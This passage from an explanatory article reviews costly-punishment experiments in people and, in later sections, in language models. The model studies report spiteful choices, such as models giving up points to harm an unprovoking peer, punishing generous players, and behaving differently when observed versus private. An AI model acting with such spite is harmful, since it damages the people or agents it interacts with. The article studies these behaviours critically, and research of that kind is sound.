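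Confrontation was much more common than on the station platforms, but it could mean as little as complaining to a friend about the friend's own behaviour. People were more likely to confront offenders whose welfare they valued. When offenders had more power than they did or had done something worse, people confronted them less often and more often gossiped and kept their distance. Confrontation was substantially rarer when one stranger had wronged another, the situation closest to the bystander games. The findings rely on participants' own accounts, and people sometimes avoid an offender to protect themselves rather than to punish.

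Victims and observers reported similar urges to punish, but victims were much more likely to confront the offender. Observers may therefore want an offence punished about as much as victims do, but not think that punishing it themselves is worth the risk.

### The evidence from small societies

The philosopher Francesco Guala distinguishes a narrow reading of punishment experiments, on which they measure a motive under controlled conditions, from a wide reading, on which they reproduce a mechanism that sustains cooperation in real life. In *Reciprocity* (2012), he accepts that the experiments are useful on the narrow reading but argues that field evidence does not support the wide one. He found no evidence that the small egalitarian societies studied by anthropologists enforce cooperation through costly punishment. Historical studies suggest that communities usually rely on institutions that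 coordinate punishment and reduce the burden on those who punish. Nicolas Baumard similarly found in a 2010 review that hunter-gatherers rarely punish cheats and usually avoid them and find other partners.

The bystander games partly support this critique, since Marlowe and colleagues found less punishment in smaller societies. But people may be willing to punish even where punishment is rare. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis point out that members of small societies meet repeatedly and have several ways to enforce a norm, so they may prefer the less burdensome ones. Punishment may also be rare because the threat of it deters people from breaking norms, as it seemed to in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. In *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, Casari (2012) also argues that field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably matters outside the laboratory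 too.

There is also some direct evidence against Guala's view. Carbonara and Fabbri cite a 2011 study by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd, which found that bystander punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation in warfare among African nomads. Guala accepts that coordinated punishment is common, so how far this finding counts against him depends on whether individuals punished at their own risk or the community punished together. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, villagers in rural Colombia could pay to reduce one another's earnings. At three of the four sites, people with a reputation for selfishness were clearly more likely to have their earnings reduced. This shows that the motive to punish extends to people's own communities, but the evidence still comes from a game.

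Retaliation in the laboratory is milder than it can be in the street, because players can lose only what they have earned. Even so, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis report that the threat of retaliation reduced the share of players in Nikiforakis's experiment who punished from 89.6 to 68.8 percent. They also mention a pensioner in Munich whom two teenagers beat severely after he asked them to stop smoking in a subway station. High rates of punishment in anonymous games therefore show that many people want free riders punished, but they don't show how often those people would confront someone who might hurt them.

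## When punishment leaves a group better off

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer, because nobody receives the money taken in fines. Net efficiency compares the group's total payoff when punishment is available, after subtracting all the costs of punishment, with its total payoff when punishment is not available.

### The break-even point

In Ann's game, each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, because the four players get back 1.6. Each deduction point destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Punishment therefore changes the group's total by

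0.6 × (extra tokens contributed) − 4 × (points assigned).

A punishment point leaves the group better off only if it raises contributions over the rest of the game by more than 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.7, tokens. Ann's five points against Dan must therefore raise contributions by about 33 tokens, which happens within two rounds if Dan starts contributing all 20 of his tokens each round. Points assigned in the last round cannot leave the group better off, whoever Ann punishes, because no contributions follow.

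In other games, the number of extra tokens needed for each point is

(cost of a point + harm it does) ÷ (group size × return per token − 1).

In the table, Ann's group of four and her price of punishment stay the same, but the pot's return varies. The last column applies if each point permanently raises contributions by one token a round.

| Return per token to each player | Group's gain per token | Extra tokens needed per point | Further rounds needed |
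|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3 |

How strongly people respond to fines matters just as much. In the sixteen-city experiment, a punishment point from a higher contributor raised the target's next contribution by 1.6 tokens in Boston and 0.4 in Muscat. If those increases lasted, the group would recover the cost of a point after five rounds in Boston and 17 in Muscat, but the game had only ten rounds.

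These figures cover only the response of the person fined. Others may contribute more because they fear a fine, so a better test compares whole games with and without punishment. Sasaki and Uchida make that comparison in a model and find that punishment raises the population's average payoff only if cooperation is valuable enough relative to its cost and fines harm the people fined enough relative to what punishers pay.

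### Short games and long games

Most early experiments lasted ten rounds or fewer, which gave groups little time to recover the cost of fines. Gächter, Renner and Sefton therefore had 207 people play for either 10 or 50 rounds in fixed groups of three, with a return of 0.5 and the same price of punishment as in Ann's game. Each punishment point had to raise contributions by 8 tokens to cover its cost to the group.

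*Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that in the ten-round game, players who could punish contributed 3.6 tokens more per round than players who could not, but earned 4.7 less. In the fifty-round game, they contributed 9.6 more and earned about 3 more. The extra contributions were worth 1.8 tokens per player per round in the short game and 4.8 in the long one, so fines must have destroyed about 6.5 tokens in the short game and 1.8 in the long one.

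Having more rounds to recover the cost of punishment is only part of the explanation. In their first ten rounds, players in the long game already contributed more and punished less than players in the short game, apparently because they knew how long they would be together. *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a University of Nottingham press release, says that the possibility of punishment was enough to keep people contributing in the long game. Earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth and final round, when players had no later rounds to consider.

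The Melbourne experiment by Engelmann and Nikiforakis shows when the gains appear. Its 30-round game had the same return and price as Ann's, so the break-even figure is 6.7 tokens per point. The table compares results per player per round for groups that could punish and groups that could not.

| Punishment and rounds | Extra tokens contributed | Points assigned | Extra tokens per point | Change in earnings |
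|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stage, rounds 1–15 | 6.4 | 0.96 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Single stage, rounds 16–30 | 10.3 | 0.29 | 36 | +5.0 |
| Open-ended, rounds 1–15 | 6.9 | 1.05 | 6.5 | −0.1 |
| Open-ended, rounds 16–30 | 8.1 | 0.80 | 10 | +1.7 |

With a single punishment stage, groups almost exactly broke even in the first half. They gained in the second half mostly because they needed far fewer fines. Their contributions also rose a little, while contributions in the groups without punishment fell. Where players could keep retaliating, fines cancelled out about two thirds of the gain from extra contributions in the second half, and the remaining gain of 1.7 tokens is not statistically significant.

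### Fourteen features at once

These experiments each changed one or two features of the game and held the rest constant. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 features at once, including the number of players (2 to 20), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could chat. Their 7,100 online participants made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions. The researchers paired each game in which players could punish with an otherwise identical one in which they could not. They built statistical models from a first wave of games, running most conditions only once. They then tested the models on 20 new pairs, aiming for a dozen groups in each version.

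Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players could give in the first wave, and from 74 to 82 percent in the second. To compare earnings across different games, the researchers scored each group on a scale where 0 is what it would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everyone contributed everything and nobody fined anyone. On average, punishment lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

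The published effects vary widely around that average, from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. But the 43 percent gain comes from the first wave, where the researchers had to pool different games to get an estimate. The second wave's estimates are more reliable, and they range from a 29 percent gain (0.63 to 0.81) to a 44 percent loss (0.72 to 0.40).

These are percentages of the score, not of earnings. In Ann's game, where the group earns 80 tokens if nobody contributes and 128 if everybody does, a fall from 0.72 to 0.40 would reduce the group's total from about 115 tokens to 99, a loss of 13 percent. The gap between the largest and smallest of the twenty estimates is probably exaggerated too, because sampling error tends to widen it. The researchers estimated that only a little over a third of the variation between conditions reflected real differences in the effect of punishment,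 and that the rest was sampling error.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time among the test games and measured how much worse their best model's predictions became. Shuffling whether players could communicate increased the error by 60 percent, more than three times as much as shuffling any other feature did. Punishment worked better when players could talk, perhaps because they could agree on what deserved a fine and who should impose it. It also worked better when they could reward one another. One group of 15 used the chat to arrange for everyone to spend all their coins on rewards every round, and earned so much that the researchers excluded it as an outlier.

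Other features helped in some games and hurt in others. The second most important was whether the coins started in the players' own accounts or in the pot. Starting them in the pot made punishment more effective if players could withdraw any amount, but less effective if they had to take all or nothing. Longer games helped only when players could communicate, and helped less when they could see one another's earnings.

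That last finding seems to conflict with the Melbourne experiment, where players could not talk and punishment still left groups better off after 15 rounds. The difference may come from how much players contributed without punishment. The Melbourne students contributed 26 percent of their tokens, while the online players contributed 73 percent and had much less room to improve. In Ann's game, a rise of 7 percentage points would be worth 0.84 tokens per player per round, which would not cover even one deduction point across the whole group.

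The return on contributions to the pot made little difference to the predictions, and the harm done by a punishment point relative to its cost made almost none. This does not contradict the break-even formula, which can be used to calculate earnings from contributions and fines, but not to predict how many fines people will impose or how others will respond.

The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of the 20 new games. Forecasters saw the rules and how well groups had done without punishment, the same information the models had. The best model explained 53 percent of the variation in results, while the academics' average forecast explained 2 percent and the laypeople's explained 5 percent. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model, although the best layperson almost tied with it.

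People find it hard to work out the combined effect of many features, but the contest was somewhat unfair to the academics because they were unpaid and typically spent about half a minute on each forecast. With only 20 games to predict, the model's lead over their average forecast falls just short of statistical significance. Success in predicting new versions of the same game also does not automatically carry over to ordinary life. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns of a large gap between these games and settings such as vaccination or recycling.

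### Why the top earners rarely punish

A group can gain from punishment while the people who punish do badly. In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) studied this with 104 participants from Boston-area colleges and universities, who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another. Players could cooperate (pay 1 unit to give the other player 2 or 3 units, depending on the version), defect (take 1 unit from the other player) or punish (pay 1 unit to remove 4 from the other player). In control sessions, they could only cooperate or defect.

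Cooperation rose from 21.2 to 52.4 percent of choices in the version with the smaller benefit, and from 43.0 to 59.7 percent in the version with the larger one. Average payoffs did not change significantly in either, because the losses from punishment nearly cancelled out the gains from cooperation. Punishing destroys 5 units, defecting only moves money from one player to the other, and cooperating adds 1 or 2 units to the pair's total, depending on the version. To break even, each punishment had to produce 5 extra cooperative choices in the first version and 2.5 in the second. The actual figures were about 4.1 and 2.9.

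Players who punished more earned less in both versions, and the five top earners in the first version never punished. Dreber and colleagues found that high earners tended to respond to a defection by defecting in return, while low earners tended to punish, so bad luck with partners does not seem to explain the pattern.

*When Punishment Pays* objects that players in this design could punish only instead of cooperating, whereas in most punishment experiments they punish after deciding whether to cooperate. They also played in pairs, where people can sustain cooperation just by copying the other player's last move. In a larger group, a player who responds to a free rider by no longer contributing hurts everyone, whereas a fine hurts only the free rider.

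The ranking of individuals by earnings is also weak evidence of whether punishment helps the group. Ben may be the top earner only because he leaves the punishing to Ann. If everyone left it to others, Dan would keep free riding.

### What the group's total leaves out

Suppose Ann assigns Dan five points and he then contributes 20 tokens in every later round. The table shows how much each player gains or loses compared with what would have happened if Ann had let him free ride.

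| Player | No later rounds | One later round | Two later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −5 | +3 | +11 |
| Ben | 0 | +8 | +16 |
| Cleo | 0 | +8 | +16 |
| Dan | −15 | −27 | −39 |
| Group | −20 | −8 | +4 |

If only one round follows the fine, all three contributors gain, but the group's total falls because Dan loses more than they gain combined. Ann's fine was therefore a mistake by the measure of net efficiency, even though she punished Dan, the only free rider, and he reformed. The same fine in the first round of a ten-round game would leave the group 88 tokens better off. Net efficiency in a short game is thus a poor test of whether a punisher chooses targets well.

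The opposite error is to approve of very harsh punishment because nobody has to use it. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) had 339 students in Sydney play 50 rounds in groups of three. Each student contributed either 20 tokens or nothing, and every token contributed paid 0.5 tokens to each member. Some groups could not punish. In others, each token a member spent on punishment removed 3 tokens from the punished member, and in the rest it removed 6. In half of the groups, each contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing to the others as a failure to contribute.

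The table compares each kind of punishment with no punishment under the same quality of records, per player and round.

| Records and harm per point | Average contribution | Points assigned | Extra tokens per point (break-even) | Change in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, 3 tokens | 12.4 | 0.64 | 11 (8) | +0.9 |
| Accurate, 6 tokens | 17.6 | 0.48 | 25 (14) | +2.7 |
| Faulty, 3 tokens | 9.6 | 1.45 | 4 (8) | −2.9 |
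| Faulty, 6 tokens | 16.0 | 0.65 | 18 (14) | +1.5 |

Only the gain of 2.7 tokens is significant in a direct comparison with no punishment, but with faulty records the harsher points also did significantly better than the milder ones. With accurate records, players almost stopped using the harsher points after the first few rounds. An unused threat doesn't lower earnings, so the group's earnings don't show how much damage the threat would do if someone made a mistake. With faulty records, players kept punishing, and some of the people they punished had contributed.

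A strong enough threat can also enforce a bad rule, so high contributions are a good sign only if contributing benefits the group. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes a version of the long game in which contributing was inefficient, designed to test whether players would enforce wasteful contributions too.

The net benefit of punishment also depends on the alternative. Groups without punishment usually had no other way to encourage cooperation, which makes punishment look better than it might beside a cheaper method. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that an appeal to participants' goodwill could produce high cooperation over many rounds without fines. Not every cheap method works as well. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*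 found that groups with costly punishment earned less at first but improved over time.

Studies should therefore report contributions and spending on punishment separately, along with the number of rounds. A group that contributes a lot but also spends a lot on fines is in a different position from one that reaches the same total with low contributions and no fines. Studies should also report what punishers paid separately from what targets lost. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models the two separately because the cost alone determines how far punishers fall behind, while the harm directly affects the group's total.

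Studies should break down the losses from fines by how much the punished members had contributed, because a fine lowers the group's total by the same amount whoever receives it. The main results from Alsobay and colleagues are group totals, which do not show whether free riders or cooperators lost the money. The researchers have published the individual decisions needed to find out.

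## Language models in one-off punishment games

In the human experiments, victims punished at least as often as bystanders and usually much harder. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, in both roles. Unlike the human participants, it punished far less often as the victim of an ungenerous partner (13 of 100 trials) than as a bystander who saw one player take points from another (98 of 100).

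### Ten models as victims and bystanders

Li and Shirado tested ten model variants from five developers. They paired an ordinary version from each developer with a reasoning version, which generates intermediate steps before it answers.

In the victim's game, the model and a partner start with 100 points each, and each can give the other 50, which is doubled when the other receives it. Li and Shirado tell the model that it gave and its partner did not, so the model now has 50 points and the partner has 200. The model can give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner, or do nothing. In the bystander's game, three players start with 100 points each. One of them, B, takes points from C, so B gains 30 and C loses 50. The model can then give up 6 points to take 30 from B.

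The first three columns of figures give the number of trials out of 100. The last gives the average smallest offer, out of 100 points, that the model would accept in an ultimatum game.

| Model | Punished as victim | Punished as bystander | Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | Smallest offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 | 95 | 10 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100 | 100 | 96 | 9 |
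| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | 74 | 81 | 3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 | 3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 92 | 97 | 100 | 20 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, reasoning on | 74 | 100 | 96 | 22 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96 | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 57 | 59 | 0 | 21 |

Every model punished at least as often when it was a bystander as when it was the victim. GPT-4o punished in 85 more trials as a bystander, o1 in 55 more, Claude with reasoning on in 26 more, and DeepSeek-R1 in 21 more. The difference was 7 trials or fewer for the other six models.

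People don't show a gap like GPT-4o's. In Zurich, nearly as many bystanders as victims punished a defector, and in Miami about half as many did. The usual formulas don't predict the gap either. Those based on spite or rivalry predict no difference between the two games, because punishing costs the same in both. Those based on reciprocity predict that the model will punish its own partner but not B. With these payoffs, Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that any player willing to fine B would also fine the partner.

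Google and Anthropic, like OpenAI, train their models as chatbots, yet Gemini and Claude punished as victims in most trials. Training a chatbot to be patient and helpful therefore doesn't seem enough to explain why a model would overlook harm to itself but still punish harm to others. The explanation would have to involve something particular to OpenAI's training, or to how its models process these two prompts.

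Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning models do less to enforce norms. Their results support this when the model is the victim, since the reasoning version punished less in all five pairs. When the model was a bystander, the reasoning version punished less in three pairs and slightly more in the other two, as Li and Shirado acknowledge. The cleanest comparisons come from Claude and Qwen, because Li and Shirado switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Reasoning made both models less likely to punish as victims, but it reduced bystander punishment only in Qwen.

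### What the prompts leave open

The two games differ in more than who was harmed. B takes points from someone, while the partner only fails to return a favour, and the model lost its 50 points by giving them away. The fine cancels B's gain exactly, but the partner saved 50 points by not giving and is still 20 ahead after paying 30. The victim also has half as much money as the bystander, and its partner can impose a fine at the same time, which B cannot.

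GPT-4o may therefore have responded to the difference between stealing and not sharing rather than to its own role. A fair test would use each offence in both roles, so that B sometimes steals from the model itself and the bystander sometimes sees a player not share.

The games are also not quite one-off, because future interaction is "uncertain" in Li and Shirado's prompts. A victim who may meet the partner again might punish to reform the partner, or hold back for fear of reprisals.

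The victim's game also probably doesn't measure a general readiness to retaliate. Rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game is punishment by a victim too, and GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 behaved almost identically in that game, accepting anything above about 10 points on average. Yet they punished in 13, 100 and 90 trials of the victim's game, respectively. By rejecting an offer of 10, they would have given up 10 points to remove 90 from the proposer, a much better rate than giving up 6 to remove 30. Li and Shirado cite earlier research showing that people behave consistently across punishment games, but these models apparently don't.

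Other models also accept low offers. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma accepted any positive offer. It also estimates Gemma's *α*, the weight Fehr and Schmidt's formula puts on getting less than the other player, at 0.454, lower than in people. That estimate looks too high for a model that accepted any positive offer, because a player with an *α* of 0.454 would reject offers below about 24 percent of the total.

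The games offer only a yes-or-no choice, so they can't measure how severely a model would punish. In Zurich, victims and bystanders differed most in how severely they punished. Li and Shirado also kept the cost of punishing fixed, whereas *Outraged AI* (2025) varied it from 0 to 9 points in a bystander game.

The punishing option always came first, and Li and Shirado leave the effect of the order to future work. A preference for the first option could have inflated the rates near 100, but it can't explain why GPT-4o chose that option 13 times in one game and 98 in the other. Also, 100 trials are 100 answers from one model to one prompt, which is very different from testing 100 people. They measure the model's response to that wording precisely but give little evidence of how it would respond to another.

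The most serious omission is that no target has behaved well, so antisocial punishment can't appear, and a model that fined everybody would get the same perfect score as one that fined only offenders. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but it fined the ungenerous partner in 79 trials and B in all 100. It may have been enforcing a standard that it doesn't follow itself, or it may have resembled the defectors in Zurich, who fined cooperators and defectors about equally when fines were cheap. Trials in which the partner gives, or B leaves C alone, would help to separate these explanations.

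### GPT-4o with and without an audience

Jordan and colleagues found that people place more trust in bystanders who punish selfishness. Cross and colleagues used GPT-4o to replicate the experiment. In their version, a player with $10 shares nothing, and a bystander can pay $2 to take $6 from that player. A chooser then decides how much money to entrust to the bystander.

In the simplest version, GPT-4o summarised what had happened, assessed the situation and decided what to do. It punished every time, much as it did in Li and Shirado's bystander game. Cross and colleagues then gave each agent a persona with a particular background and personality, and asked how that person weighed trust and fairness against making money. They also asked the agents to consider what kind of person the other player was and how that player might respond.

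With these additions, 64.8 percent of agents punished when the chooser would learn of it and 48.9 percent when the chooser would not. Only 41 percent of the people in the original experiment punished, and all of them did so in public.

Agents acting as choosers trusted punishers more than non-punishers, as people do, but the effect was smaller. Agents sent punishers 50 percent of their money and non-punishers 41 percent, while people sent 62 and 45 percent. Agents also differed from one another much less than people did. When Cross and colleagues left out the question about the other player, agents sent both kinds of bystander about 48 percent.

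The drop in private resembles what Kurzban and colleagues found in people, at the same price of punishment. This resemblance is weaker support for the simulation than it seems, because GPT-4o was trained on human writing, which contains many examples of people behaving better when someone is watching and probably includes reports of these experiments. An agent asked to play a person can therefore reproduce the pattern without having a reputation to protect.

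An agent could also have worked out that punishing would earn it money. In the public condition, it knew that the chooser would see its decision before sending money, and it had just considered how other players might respond. Cross and colleagues attribute the 16-point drop to concern for reputation and treat the punishment that remains in private as evidence of an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. The second inference doesn't follow for GPT-4o, because the rate fell from 100 to 64.8 percent when the agents received personas and another prompt, so the private rate depends heavily on which characters the researchers wrote. The private rate can be tested as a forecast of what people would do, as Cross and colleagues recommend.

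When the agents' choices were "private", they knew that the next player would not find out, but the researchers still recorded every answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a model behaves when it expects that no human will ever see what it did.

### Harming a peer who has done nothing

A study of envy gave language models a chance to harm another model without provocation. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama-4-Maverick, to choose how many points they and another model would receive. One of the three menus was:

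| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Lead over the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | +2 |

A model that maximizes only its own points should choose A. Choosing B gives up 1 point to take 5 from the peer, the same ratio as in Li and Shirado's games. Rivalry, envy or mild spite could each explain that choice. Moving from B to C takes 3 points from each side and leaves the lead unchanged, so rivalry can't explain it. Under the spite formula, only a player willing to give up more than one point to destroy one of the peer's should go past B, and that player should choose D.

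Each model first chose without any information about the peer's performance, and only this choice tests unprovoked harm. The model could then revise its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the peer had supposedly chosen.

Claude-3.7-Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B every time, including on the first turn. They gave up a point to leave a peer that had done nothing to them 5 points worse off. Claude's explanation was that both models gained and that B gave it a modest advantage in a competitive evaluation. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had presented the task as an evaluation, so Claude may have assumed that the aim was to come out ahead. The researchers describe Mistral-Small as consistently cooperative, but it also reliably chose B, even though A would have given both models more.

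In one exchange, Qwen3-30B moved from A to C after its peer chose aggressively. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite, but the peer had provoked Qwen, so revenge is at least as likely. Rivalry alone doesn't explain the choice of C, because B would have given Qwen the same lead and 3 more points.

Most of the results appear as heat maps, so it is hard to tell how often each model made such choices. Despite its label, the "self-first" score rises as a model gives up more of its own points. The researchers also had models rate their agreement with envious statements. Gemini-2.0-Flash described being outperformed as infuriating, but was the most modest of the eight models when comparing itself with an imaginary sibling. Models gave up no points by agreeing with a statement, so these answers provide little evidence of whether they would do so to harm a rival.

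Psychologists have a more neutral test, social value orientation, in which a person chooses six times among nine ways of dividing points with someone else. The score is an angle:

angle = arctan[(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)].

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a scale on which anyone who scores below −12.04 degrees is competitive. A person who keeps 90 points on average and gives the other person 40 scores about −14 degrees. Someone who only wants to maximize their own points scores no lower than about −8, so a competitive score means giving up some points to leave the other person with fewer. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, reports that language models mostly score as prosocial.

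Some methods can't detect plain spite. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how much weight a model puts on its partner's payoff, but allows only values from 0 to 1. Spite is a negative weight, so the method would have to attribute a model's spite to something else, such as a preference for inequality.

### The missing tests

There appear to be no published one-off punishment rates for models released in 2026, and no one-off tests in which any language model could pay to punish a player who had been generous. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers 38 games and 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the games was third-party punishment, but the main results concern cooperation and competition and don't include a punishment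 rate. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate one.

Results from older models don't reliably predict how newer ones behave. Affonso found that in repeated games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 6.3 percent, while the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent. In the same games, LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated in 14.3 percent of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 22.2 percent after its opponent had defected. Treating cooperators worse than defectors wasn't costly punishment here, because defecting usually earned the model more.

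*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that some models impose more fines on generous players in repeated group games, which makes the lack of a one-off test more frustrating. A suitable design already exists for people. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) gave participants 40 tokens they could spend to reduce another person's bonus, with no benefit to themselves. The targets had earned money by looking up a language model's answers, which participants might well resent. To test a model for spite, an experimenter could offer it the same choice with a target who had earned the bonus honestly. To test for antisocial punishment, the experimenter could use a target who had just given the model more than the model gave in return.

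## Language-model groups that can punish each other

One-off games show whether a model will pay to fine another player, but not whether the fine changes anyone's behaviour or provokes retaliation. To test this, researchers have put several models, or several copies of one model, into repeated games. Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

### The sixteen-city game with Qwen models

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Po Han Teo had language models play the game that students had played in sixteen cities. The players were copies of Qwen 2.5, a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

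| Parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Targeting slope, all rounds | Targeting slope, round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

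Punishment lowered the average final contribution at every size. In the human results that Teo uses for comparison, it raised the final contribution from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

This contrast comes partly from how contributions changed without punishment. Human contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, so punishment could help by preventing that decline. Qwen's contributions mostly stayed level or rose, which left less room for improvement. Punishment didn't help people in some of the sixteen cities either.

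The result also depends on what the prompt calls the punishment, and changing that one word made more difference than adding punishment did. Teo's main figures come from prompts that called it a "deduction". When the prompt called it a "fee", the 7-billion model's final contribution was 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without punishment. The 14-billion model's final contribution ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens depending on the label, although the payoffs were identical.

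In groups of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a player who contributed 10 tokens more than another received roughly six more punishment points. None of the sixteen human pools punished higher contributors more. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors, as people usually do.

A model might produce a positive slope without resenting generosity. The prompt lists what each player put in the pot and then asks for a number from 0 to 10 for each player, so a weak model might just write larger numbers beside larger contributions. An experimenter could test this by listing what each player kept instead. A model that matches numbers in this way would then appear to punish free riders.

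### Whether the fines were revenge

Teo gives two reasons to think that these models were not taking revenge. The correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero at every model size, between −0.13 and 0.12. At 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, high contributors also received more punishment in round one, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge.

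The evidence from round one is the stronger of the two, though the 7-billion-parameter model doesn't fit the pattern, because it punished high contributors less in round one and more over the whole game. Nothing in Teo's results suggests pre-emptive retaliation in round one, though it is possible.

The correlations are much weaker evidence than they seem, because the punishment prompt that Teo published shows the player only what everyone contributed in the current round, not whether anyone has fined it. A model can't retaliate for a fine it isn't shown, so the correlation would probably be near zero even for a model inclined to retaliate.

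Teo treats the slopes as a secondary observation that needs replication, because they change direction with model size and shift substantially with the wording. The software also counted any answer it could not read as zero punishment, so the models may have punished more than was recorded. Teo expects this to have little effect on the slopes and correlations, which is reasonable if unreadable answers were equally common at every level of contribution by the other players.

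### Rewards instead of fines

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a game from a 2006 experiment with people and let models reward one another as well as punish, whereas Qwen's only choice in the second stage was whether to punish. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player joined either a sanctioning group, which allowed punishments and rewards, or a group that allowed neither, and then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. Players had another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

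People in the original experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward. All nine model versions used fewer punishments than rewards.

A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean little punishment, however. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, while punishment destroys 4 tokens and a contributed token adds 0.6, as in Ann's game. The average payoff per round is therefore

40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (average punishment tokens spent).

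The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate how many tokens punishment destroyed per player and round.

| Model | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Punishments per reward | Average payoff | Destroyed by punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 | 45.7 | 3 |
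| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 | 11 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 | 43.7 | 2 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3 |

Llama players used only 6 punishments per 100 rewards, yet punishment destroyed about 4 tokens per player in each round. The ratio is low because they rewarded one another so often. GPT-4o players hardly punished and earned the most, although Llama players contributed more.

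With high reasoning, o3-mini earned less than the 40 tokens its players would have received by contributing nothing and punishing nobody. That result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five runs.

The ratio doesn't show whether the targets were free riders or cooperators. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that the models may not understand deterrence, but the models' preference for rewards could also be sensible. Two players who reward each other equally lose nothing, whereas every punishment makes the group poorer.

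### Fear of retaliation

These players could not easily take revenge, because the experimenters reshuffled their identifying labels every round. Even so, concern about retaliation or punishment appeared in about 31 percent of the explanations that the four non-reasoning models gave for their punishments and rewards. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories, and this one covered any wish to avoid being punished, so the figure doesn't measure fear of revenge alone.

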